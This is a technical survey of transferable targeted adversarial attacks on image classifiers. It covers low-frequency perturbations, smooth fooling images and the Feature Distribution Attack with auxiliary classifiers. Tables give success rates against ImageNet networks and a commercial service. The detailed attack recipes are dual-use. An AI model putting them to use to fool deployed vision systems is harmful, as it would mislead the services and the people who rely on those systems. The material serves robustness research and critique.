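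Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to image size, since CIFAR-10's small images lack the wide range of frequencies found in larger photographs. But the networks were also trained differently. The CIFAR-10 network learned from iterative attacks, while the ImageNet network learned from perturbations computed on other networks. The table shows that an ordinary ten-step attack fooled the ImageNet network 96% of the time. Low frequencies may have helped on ImageNet because that network's training covered less, in which case image size would not be the main cause.

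The smooth perturbations were also easier to see. At a per-pixel budget of 16, Sharma and colleagues judged the unrestricted perturbations invisible but could see those limited to 128 by 128 coefficients or fewer, although the photographs remained easy to recognise. Perturbations with the same budget can therefore differ in visibility, and part of the gain against defended networks comes with a more noticeable change that the budget does not measure.

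### Low-frequency fooling images

*Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions* (Wujunde, 2019) reports much higher targeted transfer. It begins with fooling images, which are meaningless to people but which a network confidently assigns to some class. An attacker can make one without a photograph by adjusting pixels until the class score is high. The results usually look like fine noise, and Wujunde suspected that this noise reflects the structure of the particular network. If so, smooth fooling images should work on more networks.

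Wujunde computed fooling images for one class, starfish, on the network VGG19 and tested 100 from each method on four other networks. Unrestricted images transferred 1 to 2% of the time. When the attacker adjusted Fourier coefficients, which describe an image by its frequencies much as the DCT does, 72 to 83% transferred. The best method, at 91 to 96%, used gradient descent to adjust a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. A simple enough network of this kind can only produce smooth images.

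In one of Wujunde's comparisons, images drawn by the same kind of small network, but found by an evolutionary search rather than gradients, transferred in 0 to 1% of cases, so low frequency alone was evidently not enough. Another successful method rotated, scaled and shifted the image at random during the attack, and the 2018 contest had shown that such random changes can improve targeted transfer without any explicit frequency limit.

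To attack a real photograph, Wujunde trained a second network that takes the photograph and produces an altered version, an approach that the later low-frequency attack LFAA shares. One part of its training objective keeps the result similar to the original. Another is a feature loss computed on late layers of VGG19:

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(z_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi(\tilde{x}_j) \right\rVert_2^2 ,$$

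where $\phi$ gives the features, the $z_i$ are smooth fooling images and the $\tilde{x}_j$ are altered photographs. The attack thus moves photographs towards the average features of many examples, which is close to what Inkawhich and colleagues proposed after their single-image attack failed on ImageNet. The smooth images serve as a model for the features. The objective penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, but no filter stops the final perturbation from containing high frequencies.

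The four other networks classified 93 to 98% of the altered images as starfish when each photograph was optimised separately, and 87 to 92% when one trained network was used for all photographs. The commercial service Clarifai gave the intended label in 94% and 86% of cases, respectively. In 2016, Liu and colleagues had tested Clarifai with varied target classes and larger distortions. Only 2% of the images they computed on a single network, and 18% of those they computed on several networks together, received a label close to the target.

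| | Sharma and colleagues, 2018 | Sharma and colleagues, 2019 | Wujunde, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker smoothed | The gradient | The perturbation | The fooling images whose features the attack copies |
| Surrogates | One ordinary and four adversarially trained | One or three, either ordinary or adversarially trained | VGG19 |
| Limit on the change | 32 per pixel | 32 per pixel | None per pixel; root-mean-square change of 3.4 to 5.7 |
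| Target class | Assigned for each image | Assigned for each image | Starfish in the main tests |
| Targeted success on unseen ordinary networks | 29.6% | 0.6 to 10% | 87 to 98% |

Several of these differences could raise Wujunde's figures. Wujunde chose starfish because they look unlike most other objects, and a single class cannot represent the other 999. A root-mean-square limit lets an attacker change a few pixels by far more than 32 while leaving most of the image unchanged. Wujunde attacked only ordinary networks, and the mask had barely improved attacks on those when the surrogates were ordinary too. The gain seems more likely to come from the features of the target class than from the frequencies of the perturbation, although Wujunde's tests do not separate the two.

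The figures also need some caution. A separate comparison in the paper divides success by distortion, and its values for the best kind of fooling image imply a success rate of 63 to 70% at a root-mean-square change of 5.2, while the main results give 87 to 92% at 5.7. The comparison with earlier attacks lists 63% on Inception v3 for a method that Wujunde describes as unusable for targeted attacks, so that number is very unlikely to be a targeted success rate.

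### Adversarially trained models after 2019

Sharma and colleagues left open why adversarial training had done so little against low-frequency perturbations. Robustness to them might be inherently hard to achieve, or the training might have included too few smooth perturbations. Later studies of defences are relevant to this question, but they test networks with noise, filters or perturbations computed on the same network, and do not measure targeted transfer.

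*Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) reports the closest match to the 2019 result. It compares ordinary networks with ones trained against an iterative attack. The training made the networks much less sensitive to high-frequency noise but barely improved their robustness to very low-frequency signals, even with an added method designed to make the network concentrate on low frequencies. The weakness therefore extends beyond the older defences from the 2017 contest.

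Other studies suggest why it persists. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) splits images into low and high frequencies, and its results indicate that adversarially trained networks classify mostly by the low ones. An attacker therefore has to change those frequencies to change the network's answer. Consistent with this, *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations computed on robust networks tend to be low-frequency even when no mask restricts them.

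This last result makes it less likely that the weakness comes from a shortage of smooth training examples, at least for networks trained on attacks against themselves. If those attacks shift towards low frequencies as the network becomes more robust, its training will include many smooth perturbations, yet the weakness remains. The explanation could still hold for the ImageNet networks of 2019, which were trained on perturbations computed on other models.

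*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* found that perturbations damage ordinary networks at both low and high frequencies, in proportions that vary with the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the damage was mainly at low frequencies. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) still assumed that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency signals. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), an ordinary ImageNet network relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, and it differed from an adversarially trained network mainly at middle frequencies. An attacker who knows only that the victim is undefended therefore has no single best frequency band to choose, and the training data may matter as much as the defence.

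## The Feature Distribution Attack of 2020

The Activation Attack moved an image's features towards those of one target photograph, and it rarely worked on ImageNet. In 2020, Inkawhich and colleagues introduced the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), which replaced the photograph with a description of the whole target class that small neural networks learn from many examples. With a single ImageNet surrogate and the usual perturbation budget of 16, FDA raised targeted success from about 2% to as much as 31%. The researchers also used the small networks to study why some layers transfer better than others.

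### One classifier per class and layer

The attacker starts with a trained surrogate, keeps its weights fixed and chooses a layer $l$ and a class $c$. A separate network, the auxiliary classifier $g_{l,c}$, takes the feature map $f_l(x)$ and returns one number between 0 and 1:

$$g_{l,c}(f_l(x)) = p(y=c \mid f_l(x)).$$

The number is the estimated probability that the features come from an image of class $c$. A classifier for fire trucks, for example, only separates fire trucks from everything else. It does not receive the pixels or anything the surrogate computes above layer $l$.

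Each auxiliary classifier has two hidden layers of 200 units each and one output unit. To train them, Inkawhich and colleagues ran photographs from the ImageNet training set through the surrogate up to layer $l$ and used the resulting feature maps as examples. They describe the batches as unbiased, which presumably means they balanced images of the classifier's class against images of all others. Only about one ImageNet photograph in a thousand belongs to a given class, so a classifier trained on unbalanced batches could be right 99.9% of the time by always returning a value near 0.

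These classifiers have few layers but many weights, because each needs one input for every number in the feature map. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, the ResNet-50 layer that worked best produces 1,024 grids of 14 by 14 numbers, or 200,704 numbers in all. Connecting those to 200 hidden units takes about 40 million weights, more than ResNet-50 has. The team's follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), instead uses a convolutional design that needs about 1.3 million weights at the same layer.

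The attack needs a separate classifier for each class at each layer. The researchers examined 14 layers of DenseNet-121, 14 of ResNet-50 and 10 of VGG19. Covering all 1,000 classes would have taken 38,000 classifiers, so they ran most of their tests on ten classes, which took 380. An attacker who already knows the best layer and wants one target class needs only one classifier. Later researchers still saw the extra training as a drawback. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, said it takes a lot of computation, and *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) makes a similar point.

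### From classifier to perturbation

To compute a perturbation, the attacker removes the surrogate's layers above layer $l$ and attaches the auxiliary classifier for the target class. The combined model takes an image and returns the probability that its layer-$l$ features belong to the target class. Both parts are neural networks, so the attacker can compute the gradient of that probability with respect to the pixels.

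The loss is the binary cross-entropy between the probability and 1, which reduces to

$$J_{FDA} = -\log g_{l,y^*}(f_l(x+\delta)) .$$

The loss is about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01 and about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. The attacker lowers it with ten steps of the momentum attack, each of which moves a pixel by 1.6.

In the earlier example of a two-feature layer, the attack on a single photograph fell short of the target class because it also copied the second feature, which reflected the street. A classifier trained on fire trucks in many streets should learn to rely on the first feature. Its gradient would then point along that feature, and the same amount of movement would end inside the target class.

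However, an auxiliary classifier is a neural network, so small perturbations can fool it too. A high probability therefore does not prove that the altered features resemble those of real fire trucks. Checking the resemblance requires testing how the images affect other models.

### Three versions of the objective

Inkawhich and colleagues tested three versions. Plain FDA only raises the probability of the target class:

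$$\max_\delta \; p(y^* \mid f_l(x+\delta)).$$

FDA+ms, for "minimise source", also lowers the probability of the correct class $y$:

$$\max_\delta \; \lambda\, p(y^* \mid f_l(x+\delta)) - (1-\lambda)\, p(y \mid f_l(x+\delta)).$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.8, so the target class counts four times as much as the image's correct class. This version needs a second auxiliary classifier, trained on the correct class.

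FDA+fd, for "feature disruption", rewards any change in the features, measured relative to their original size:

$$\max_\delta \; p(y^* \mid f_l(x+\delta)) + \eta\, \frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert_2} .$$

If the original feature map has length 50 and the perturbation moves it by 25, the fraction is 0.5. The researchers weight this fraction by $\eta$ = 0.000001. Both extra terms are meant to push the image away from its starting point, on the assumption that it must leave its own class before it can reach another.

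### The best layer for each surrogate

The main experiment compared layers, using VGG19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 in turn as the surrogate for attacking the other two. Ten ImageNet classes were picked at random: grey owl, goose, bulldog, hippo, cannon, fire truck, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign. Each validation image from these classes that both the surrogate and the attacked model classified correctly was aimed at each of the nine other classes. The networks could still output any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which made the task much harder than on CIFAR-10.

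| Surrogate | Best layer for FDA+fd | Average targeted success | Lead over the best earlier attack, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | End of the third of four blocks | 34% | 32 in targeted success, 14 in error rate (victim ResNet-50) |
| ResNet-50 | Fifth of six units in the third of four groups | 18% | 17 in targeted success, 27 in error rate (victim DenseNet-121) |
| VGG19 | Sixth of the last eight convolutional layers | 2.3% | 2 in targeted success, 15 in error rate (victim ResNet-50) |

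All three versions of FDA had higher targeted success rates than the earlier momentum attack, projected gradient descent and Activation Attack. FDA+fd did best, followed by FDA+ms and then plain FDA. FDA+fd also caused the most errors when it attacked early layers, but FDA+ms caused the most when it attacked later ones. Plain FDA routinely caused fewer errors than the Activation Attack but reached the target class more often, which suggests that the auxiliary classifier improves the direction of the perturbation rather than its strength.

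As with the Activation Attack, the choice of victim hardly affected which layer worked best. Attacking the best layers also worked better than attacking the logits. In two of the networks, the best layer is about three-quarters of the way through, although researchers often call these layers "intermediate" or "middle". DenseNet-121's best layer comes after 42 of its 58 dense layers, and ResNet-50's comes after 12 of its 16 units.

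### Results with a thousand classes

Inkawhich and colleagues then trained one classifier for each of the 1,000 classes at the best layer of DenseNet-121 and at the best layer of ResNet-50, 2,000 in total. They left out VGG19 as a surrogate because it had performed so poorly. They drew a random target class for each image and averaged the results over four random sets of 10,000 images, with standard deviations below one percentage point. Each table cell gives the error rate followed by the targeted success rate.

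| Surrogate → victim | Projected gradient descent | Momentum | FDA | FDA+ms | FDA+fd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → VGG19 | 23.1% / 0.3% | 48.6% / 1.4% | 64.9% / 15.5% | 91.9% / 21.7% | 81.2% / 29.0% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 21.4% / 0.6% | 45.5% / 2.2% | 64.3% / 18.1% | 91.9% / 23.4% | 81.7% / 30.9% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 20.2% / 0.5% | 44.3% / 2.9% | 56.4% / 12.6% | 87.3% / 15.9% | 82.6% / 24.3% |
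| ResNet-50 → VGG19 | 22.4% / 0.3% | 46.7% / 1.3% | 54.6% / 6.9% | 85.3% / 10.2% | 78.9% / 15.9% |

When attacks are transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the targeted success rate is 2.2% for the momentum attack, 18.1% for plain FDA and 30.9% for FDA+fd. FDA+fd averages about 30% from DenseNet-121 and 20% from ResNet-50, close to the 34% and 18% in the ten-class test, so the ten classes were not unusually easy.

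The gain reflects better targeting, not just more errors. Of the images that ResNet-50 misclassified, about 5% went to the target class after the momentum attack and 38% after FDA+fd. FDA+ms caused the most errors, but only about a quarter of them went to the target class. Even after the best attack, about half of all images were assigned to a class that was neither the correct one nor the target.

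The comparison favours FDA in three ways. The attacker needs the surrogate's training images, or similar ones, to train the auxiliary classifiers, whereas the momentum attack needs only the surrogate. A NeurIPS reviewer of the follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020), objected to the same comparison there, especially because the victims had been trained on the same images, but generally accepted the authors' reply. The researchers also chose the best layers by testing on the same victims. This probably matters less, because the curves for different victims had the same shape and 990 of the classes were new. Finally, every attack took ten steps. According to Gu and colleagues, later work found that such short runs had made targeted transfer look harder than it is.

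### How a weight of one millionth can matter

The success of FDA+fd is puzzling because the disruption term has so little weight. If the perturbation changed the features by their full original length, the term would add only 0.000001 to an objective whose other part can be as large as 1. Yet adding the term raised targeted success by 9 to 13.5 percentage points in all four pairings. Inkawhich and colleagues write only that they found the weight experimentally. In their follow-up, they searched again and chose the same weight for DenseNet-121 and 0.00001 for ResNet-50, also without an explanation.

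The formulas suggest one. Since the momentum attack rescales every gradient, only the balance between the objective's terms counts. That balance changes during the attack. If the auxiliary classifier gives the target class probability $p$, the gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to $1-p$. At $p = 0.5$, this factor is 500,000 times as large as the disruption term's weight. At $p = 0.999999$ the two are equal, and at higher probabilities the disruption term may determine most of the step. (The exact crossover also depends on how strongly the pixels affect each term.)

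The attack may well reach such probabilities early. In one of the tests described below, the researchers moved images in tiny steps, about 0.013 on the scale of 0 to 255, until an auxiliary classifier was 99.9% confident. Reaching that confidence in another class took, on average, only 40 to 100 more steps than reaching it in the image's own class. Even 100 of those steps add up to less than one step of the actual attack. The classifier may therefore be nearly certain after two or three steps of the attack, with most of the budget still unused.

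The disruption term could help during those remaining steps, even though its formula does not include the target class. The distance between the altered and original features grows fastest in the direction the features have already moved. If the first steps moved them towards the target class, the term would push them farther in that direction. The researchers did not test this explanation, but recording the classifier's probability at every step would be a simple check.

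Their untargeted experiments at least show that the disruption term is powerful on its own. With VGG19 as the victim, they compared an attack that lowers the probability of the correct class, an attack that only disrupts features, and a combination of both. At the best layers, the combination had an average error rate of 37% with a budget of 4 and 79% with a budget of 8, 9 and 27 points above the best output-layer attack. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, disruption alone did slightly better still. Lowering the probability alone often did worse than the momentum attack, which would make sense if the auxiliary classifier stops being useful after a few steps.

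### From task-specific to model-specific features

Inkawhich and colleagues suggested that targeted success peaks at the depth where the surrogate's features turn from task-specific to model-specific. In their view, a network's earlier layers build up features that suit the task and the data, and any good network for the same task will need similar ones. Once those features can represent the classes, the remaining layers adapt them to that particular network's output. Attacks on layers before this change would lack a well-represented target class to aim at, while attacks on later layers would target features peculiar to the surrogate.

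This extends the finding of Yosinski and colleagues that features become less general with depth, and it is more specific because it ties a property of the network to one measurable layer. Four tests support the claim, all of which use the auxiliary classifiers.

### Disruption in the surrogate and the victim

The most direct test follows a perturbation through both networks. The researchers defined the disruption at a layer as the rise in the target class's probability, as measured by the auxiliary classifier there:

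$$D_l = p(y^* \mid f_l(x+\delta)) - p(y^* \mid f_l(x)).$$

If the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.82, the disruption is 0.8, or 80%. Measuring disruption in a victim model requires classifiers trained on that model's own features, which a real attacker would not have.

The momentum attack strongly disrupted only the surrogate's last layers and disrupted the victims very little. FDA+fd behaved similarly when it attacked one of the last layers. When it attacked a very early layer, it disrupted the early layers most and the deeper ones less. The victims still misclassified many of these images, so the disturbance evidently grew through the network, but not in the direction of the target class. Attacks on the best layers strongly disrupted much of both the surrogate and the victims. Disruption in the victims' layers peaked at about 80% with DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 as the surrogate and about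 40% with VGG19, which matches VGG19's poor results.

FDA maximises disruption at the attacked layer of the surrogate, so the value there was bound to be high and is not evidence. The values in the victims are better evidence. The victims' classifiers were trained on a different network's features and played no part in the attack, yet they also assigned the altered images to the target class. That would be unlikely if the attack had only fooled one auxiliary classifier in the surrogate.

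Disruption reached about 80% inside the victims, but their final answer was the target class in only 34% of cases with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and 18% with ResNet-50. Inkawhich and colleagues partly explained this gap in their follow-up, where they found that disruption from a single-layer attack falls sharply in the last few layers of both the surrogate and the victim. Features that look almost certainly like the target class halfway through a network can therefore still lead to a different answer. This finding qualifies the earlier description of high disruption throughout the networks, and it led the researchers to combine several layers and the output in one attack.

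### Agreement with the surrogate's output

Another test measures how closely the auxiliary classifiers at each layer agree with the surrogate's final answer. For one image, the researchers took the scores of the ten auxiliary classifiers at a layer, before conversion to probabilities, and the surrogate's ten logits for the same classes. They converted each list into probabilities that add up to 1, written here as $P_l$ and $Q$, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

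$$D_{KL}(P_l \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{c} P_l(c) \log \frac{P_l(c)}{Q(c)} .$$

Suppose there were only two classes and the surrogate gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence would be about 0.31 for a layer whose classifiers gave 0.6 and 0.4, and about 0.002 for a layer whose classifiers gave 0.88 and 0.12. The researchers averaged the divergence over 500 images and plotted its inverse, which they called correlation.

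In all three networks, the correlation was low in early layers and high in late ones, and it began to rise sharply just after the best layer for attacks. Inkawhich and colleagues concluded that classifiers in later layers start to overfit the surrogate's architecture, while the features at the best layer are still mostly specific to the task.

The sharp rise is weaker evidence than it looks. The vertical axis of Inkawhich and colleagues' plot goes up to 250, which suggests that they plotted the reciprocal of the divergence. Taking the reciprocal can make even a steady decline look like a sudden change. If the divergence fell in equal steps over five layers, from 0.020 to 0.016, 0.012, 0.008 and 0.004, the plotted values would be 50, 63, 83, 125 and 250. The researchers advised readers to look at the shape of the curves rather than the values, but taking the reciprocal distorts the shape.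 A plot of the divergence itself would show whether anything changes abruptly at the best layer.

The auxiliary classifiers could also agree with the surrogate's output simply because both are accurate. As features separate the classes better, the auxiliary classifiers should become more accurate, and two accurate classifiers agree on most images. High agreement therefore does not show that the features are specific to that surrogate. A direct test would compare features from the same layer, or the classifiers trained on them, across different networks.

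### Saliency maps

The researchers also looked at which parts of a photograph the auxiliary classifiers rely on. They used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient of a classifier's output over several noisy copies of an image. The pixels with the largest average gradients influence the output most.

In DenseNet-121, the classifiers at the early layers responded to large areas across the whole image. At the best layer and another strong one shortly before it, they responded to more specific regions, which were also important at the final layer. From this and the agreement test, the researchers concluded that the best layer already uses the same parts of the image as the output but does not yet agree closely with the output's scores. Perturbing those regions could then affect the final classification without depending too much on the surrogate.

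The evidence, which the researchers present as qualitative, is a small set of example images from DenseNet-121, with more from ResNet-50 in the appendix. It fits the part of the hypothesis about early layers, whose features do not yet seem to locate the object. It does little to explain why late layers transfer poorly, since their classifiers respond to the same regions as those of the best layer.

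### Class separability

The last test measures how far apart the classes are in each layer. For a given image, the researchers ran FDA with very small steps until the auxiliary classifier for some class was more than 99.9% confident, and used the number of steps as the distance to that class. The separability of a layer is the average distance to other classes minus the average distance to the image's own class.

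Every layer the researchers measured separated the classes to some extent, even the layers near the input. Classes were generally easiest to separate in DenseNet-121 and much harder to separate in VGG19 than in the other two networks. This agrees with the three networks' success rates as surrogates. The researchers reasoned that when classes are well separated, a perturbation aimed at one of them is less likely to end up near another.

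Because FDA itself supplies the distances, the test partly measures how the attack's own tools behave. The number of steps depends on where the classes lie and on how steeply the classifier's confidence rises, which can vary with the layer's size and how training went. The comparison between surrogates covers only three networks.

Other results also suggest that separability explains at most part of VGG19's weakness. Gao and colleagues ran the ordinary momentum attack against ResNet-50 with a budget of about 18 and twenty steps. The attack reached the target class in 0.68% of cases with VGG19 as the surrogate and 2.44% with DenseNet-121. VGG19 is therefore a poor ImageNet surrogate even for an attack that does not use auxiliary classifiers. Poorly separated features could explain both failures, but so could other differences between the networks. The architecture alone does not explain them,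 because the Activation Attack reached 55.6% from a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10.

### Does the best layer depend only on the surrogate?

All four tests are correlational. The researchers found the best layers by trying them against victims, then looked for other quantities that changed at about the same depth. Many things change with depth in a network, so some will change near the best layer by chance or for unrelated reasons. All three networks were convolutional and trained on the same photographs, so it is hard to tell features the task requires from features the shared data produced. A stronger test would be to use these measurements to predict a new network's best layer before attacking any victim. The team had done something similar for the Activation Attack on SVHN, with different measurements.

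If the peak marks a fixed point in the surrogate, as the hypothesis holds, it should stay in place when the attacker switches to a different feature loss. Gao and colleagues matched statistics of feature maps instead of using auxiliary classifiers, and on ResNet-50 with random target classes, their attack worked best from the same unit as FDA. For DenseNet-121, however, the best layer moved from the end of the third block to the 14th of 16 layers in the fourth. The Activation Attack had worked best from a much earlier layer of DenseNet-121, about a third of the way down the list of layers tested.

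Even with auxiliary classifiers, the best layer shifted slightly. When Inkawhich and colleagues used the leaner design and tried a slightly different selection of layers, DenseNet-121's best layer was the 18th of 24 in the third block rather than the last, but the first paper had not tried the 18th. The larger shifts between losses are harder to reconcile with a single turning point. They could still fit a looser version of the hypothesis, in which a range of layers holds features that other networks share and each loss works best on a different part of that range. An attacker who changes the loss should therefore search for the best layer again.

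## Several layers, other training data and feature statistics, 2020 to 2021

The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) could alter an image so that its features partway through a network indicated the target class with near certainty, yet the network often still output another class. In a 2020 follow-up, Inkawhich and colleagues reduced this mismatch by attacking several layers and the output together. They also tested transfer between surrogate and victim models trained on different photographs or different labels. In 2021, Gao and colleagues returned to copying the features of a single photograph, which needs no auxiliary classifiers, but changed how the attack compares two feature maps.

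### Several layers in one objective

The multi-layer attack builds on FDA+fd, the strongest single-layer version. For a set $L$ of $N$ layers, it maximises

$$\sum_{l \in L} \lambda_l \left[ p(y^* \mid f_l(x+\delta)) + \eta\, \frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert_2} \right] - \gamma\, J(x+\delta, y^*) .$$

The part in square brackets is the single-layer objective, with a separate auxiliary classifier at each layer. The weights $\lambda_l$ add up to 1, and the researchers set them all equal. $J$ is the cross-entropy at the surrogate's output, which the momentum attack also uses. With $N$ layers, the attack is called FDA(N) without this last term and FDA(N)+xent with it.

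The weight $\gamma$, found by a search, was only 0.0001. It may still matter for the same reason that the tiny disruption weight $\eta$ seems to. Once the auxiliary classifiers are nearly certain, the output term could determine much of each step, because its gradient stays strong while the surrogate gives the target class a low probability.

The researchers chose the layers one at a time, using 200 held-out images. They started with the best single layer, then repeatedly added the layer that helped most, and stopped at five, when another layer no longer helped. For ResNet-50, which has 14 candidate layers, choosing five this way takes 60 trials, whereas testing every set of five would take 2,002. The search can miss the best set because it never drops a layer it has already chosen.

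The researchers searched for layers using DenseNet-121 as the victim when ResNet-50 was the surrogate, and vice versa. They then used the same layers against all other victims.

Each extra layer requires another auxiliary classifier for every target class. Training one takes 8,000 batches of 64 feature maps, or about half a million examples. Inkawhich and colleagues consider this little computation, and for a single target class it probably is. But an attacker who wants to be able to target any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through five layers needs 5,000 classifiers per surrogate.

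### Why one layer is not enough

An auxiliary classifier and the surrogate's own upper layers receive the same feature map but use it differently. For example, a layer might have two features, with the auxiliary classifier outputting a high probability whenever the first exceeds 4, and the upper layers predicting the target class only when their sum exceeds 8. Moving the features from (0, 0) to (6, 0) satisfies the classifier, but the surrogate still predicts another class. The cross-entropy term would also increase the second feature.

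For each attack, Inkawhich and colleagues used 5,000 altered images to measure disruption, the rise in the target class's probability at each layer. Disruption dropped sharply in the last few layers, supporting their view that a single-layer attack does not reliably make even the surrogate predict the target class.

Adding the cross-entropy term raised disruption in the last layers and left it about the same in the early and middle ones. This happened in both the surrogate and the victim, although the attack had used only the surrogate's output. Adding intermediate layers also had local effects in both networks. The second layer chosen, which was closer to the input than the first, raised disruption in the early layers, and the fourth, which was closer to the output, raised it in the late ones.

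### Results between ImageNet models

For each pair of networks, the main experiment used 15,000 photographs that both networks classified correctly. The researchers targeted five random classes for each photograph, so every figure below comes from 75,000 attacks. Each attack took ten steps of size 2 within a perturbation budget of 16. The second row adds the skip gradient method, which changes the weight of the gradient passing through a network's shortcut connections.

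| Attack | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG16 | ResNet-50 → MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Momentum with skip gradients | 4.5% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| One layer | 19.4% | 13.6% | 7.1% | 20.4% | 35.3% |
| One layer and cross-entropy | 40.3% | 24.9% | 13.2% | 37.4% | 65.3% |
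| Three layers | 31.0% | 26.1% | 11.8% | 22.2% | 37.1% |
| Four layers | 38.1% | 30.7% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 67.5% |
| Five layers | 38.6% | 31.0% | 15.1% | 44.4% | 68.2% |
| Five layers and cross-entropy | 57.9% | 43.5% | 22.9% | 50.1% | 77.1% |

For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, targeted success rises from 3.0% with the momentum attack to 19.4% with one layer, 38.6% with five layers, and 57.9% with five layers and the cross-entropy term. The victim's error rate barely changes between the one-layer attack (90.3%) and the full attack (90.9%), but the share of those errors that go to the target class rises from 21% to 64%. Adding the cross-entropy term to the five-layer attack lowers the error rate from 94.2% to 90.9%.

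A late layer and the cross-entropy term seem to have partly the same effect. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, adding the second and third layers barely helped, but adding the fourth, halfway through the network's last block, almost doubled targeted success from 22.2% to 43.7%. With cross-entropy already in the objective, the fourth layer added only about 8 points. But with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, an earlier layer contributed something that cross-entropy did not. Adding it as a second layer raised success against DenseNet-121 by 9 points without cross-entropy and by 11 points with it.

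These results also show that a network's late layers are a poor choice to attack on their own, but that adding one to the best intermediate layers can help a great deal. Late layers are therefore not always too specific to their network to be useful in an attack.

Comparing the full attack with the single-layer attack somewhat overstates the progress since the first FDA paper. That paper reported 24.3% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 30.9% in the opposite direction, compared with 19.4% and 20.4% for the follow-up's single-layer attack. The follow-up used smaller auxiliary classifiers, slightly different layers and larger steps, any of which could explain the difference. The full attack improves on the older figures by about 34 points in one direction and 19 in the other.

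As in the first FDA paper, the limit of ten steps may understate what the momentum attack can do.

Success also depends heavily on the victim model. The highest success rate, 77.1%, is for a transfer between two DenseNets, while neither surrogate reached 25% against MobileNetV2. The search for layers did not involve MobileNetV2, VGG16 or DenseNet-201, yet the attack did much better on the last two than on MobileNetV2.

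### Extra layers or extra surrogates

To improve transfer, an attacker could add surrogate networks instead of layers. Inkawhich and colleagues compared the two approaches by running the momentum attack on one to five networks at once and FDA(N)+xent on one to five layers of a single network. They added DenseNet-161, ResNet-101, VGG19 and ResNet-34 to the original surrogate, in that order.

Using several layers worked better by a wide margin in almost every case. Larger ensembles generally did better than smaller ones, but success usually rose most when the added surrogate was closely related to the victim. For example, adding VGG19 sharply raised success against VGG16, and adding the two other ResNets gave the largest gain against ResNet-50. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture cannot count on having a closely related surrogate.

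The ensemble attack needs several trained networks, while the feature attack needs the training data and the auxiliary classifiers, so the comparison is not between equal resources. The two approaches can also be combined. The researchers left this for later, and in their next paper they attacked the features of two or three surrogates together.

In another test, the attacks started from random noise instead of a photograph and ran for 200 steps with no limit on the size of the change. The target was again a random class. An output-layer attack from ResNet-50 transferred to DenseNet-121 in 10.1% of cases, and FDA(4)+xent in 65.8%. Wujunde's earlier fooling images had transferred well when they were smooth, but in only 1 to 2% of cases otherwise. The FDA(4)+xent result suggests that a feature loss can produce transferable fooling images without an explicit limit on their frequencies. The comparison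 is loose because Wujunde used a different surrogate and targeted only starfish.

### When the training data or labels differ

An attacker often can't get a surrogate trained on the same photographs as the victim, because the victim's owner may keep the training data secret. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore trained networks on smaller datasets whose broader classes each merge several ImageNet classes.

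Datasets A and B have 15 classes each. Ten class names, such as "bird", "snake" and "boat", appear in both, but the datasets have no photographs in common. The birds in A are bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies, while those in B include robins and chickadees. Networks trained on one dataset correctly classified about 95% of that dataset's test images and 81 to 88% of the other dataset's images from the shared classes. Dataset C has 20 classes.

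Every row of the table uses a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a DenseNet-121 as the victim. In the second row, both models were trained on the same data, which is the usual case.

| Surrogate's data → victim's data | Momentum | One layer | Five layers | Five layers and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 11.7% | 45.8% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| B → B | 21.4% | 60.8% | 75.4% | 78.5% |
| All of ImageNet → B | 3.3% | 21.0% | 45.5% | 36.3% |
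| A → all of ImageNet | 0.9% | 6.9% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| C → all of ImageNet | 2.7% | 14.1% | 22.4% | 23.9% |

With different photographs but the same shared classes, the strongest attack's success rate fell from 78.5% to 63.1%, and the momentum attack's fell by nearly half. In the opposite direction, from B to A, the strongest attack reached 56.2%. Features that indicate a bird evidently carry over from one set of bird species to another. These figures are not comparable with the 57.9% above, because each attack aimed at one of only nine other classes.

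The cross-entropy term did harm only in the third row, where the surrogate distinguished 1,000 narrow classes and the victim 15 broad ones. It lowered targeted success by 9 points with five layers, and also lowered it with every smaller number of layers. When the victim used dataset A instead, the drop was 8 points. Inkawhich and colleagues think the two networks' decision boundaries were too different for the surrogate's to be useful.

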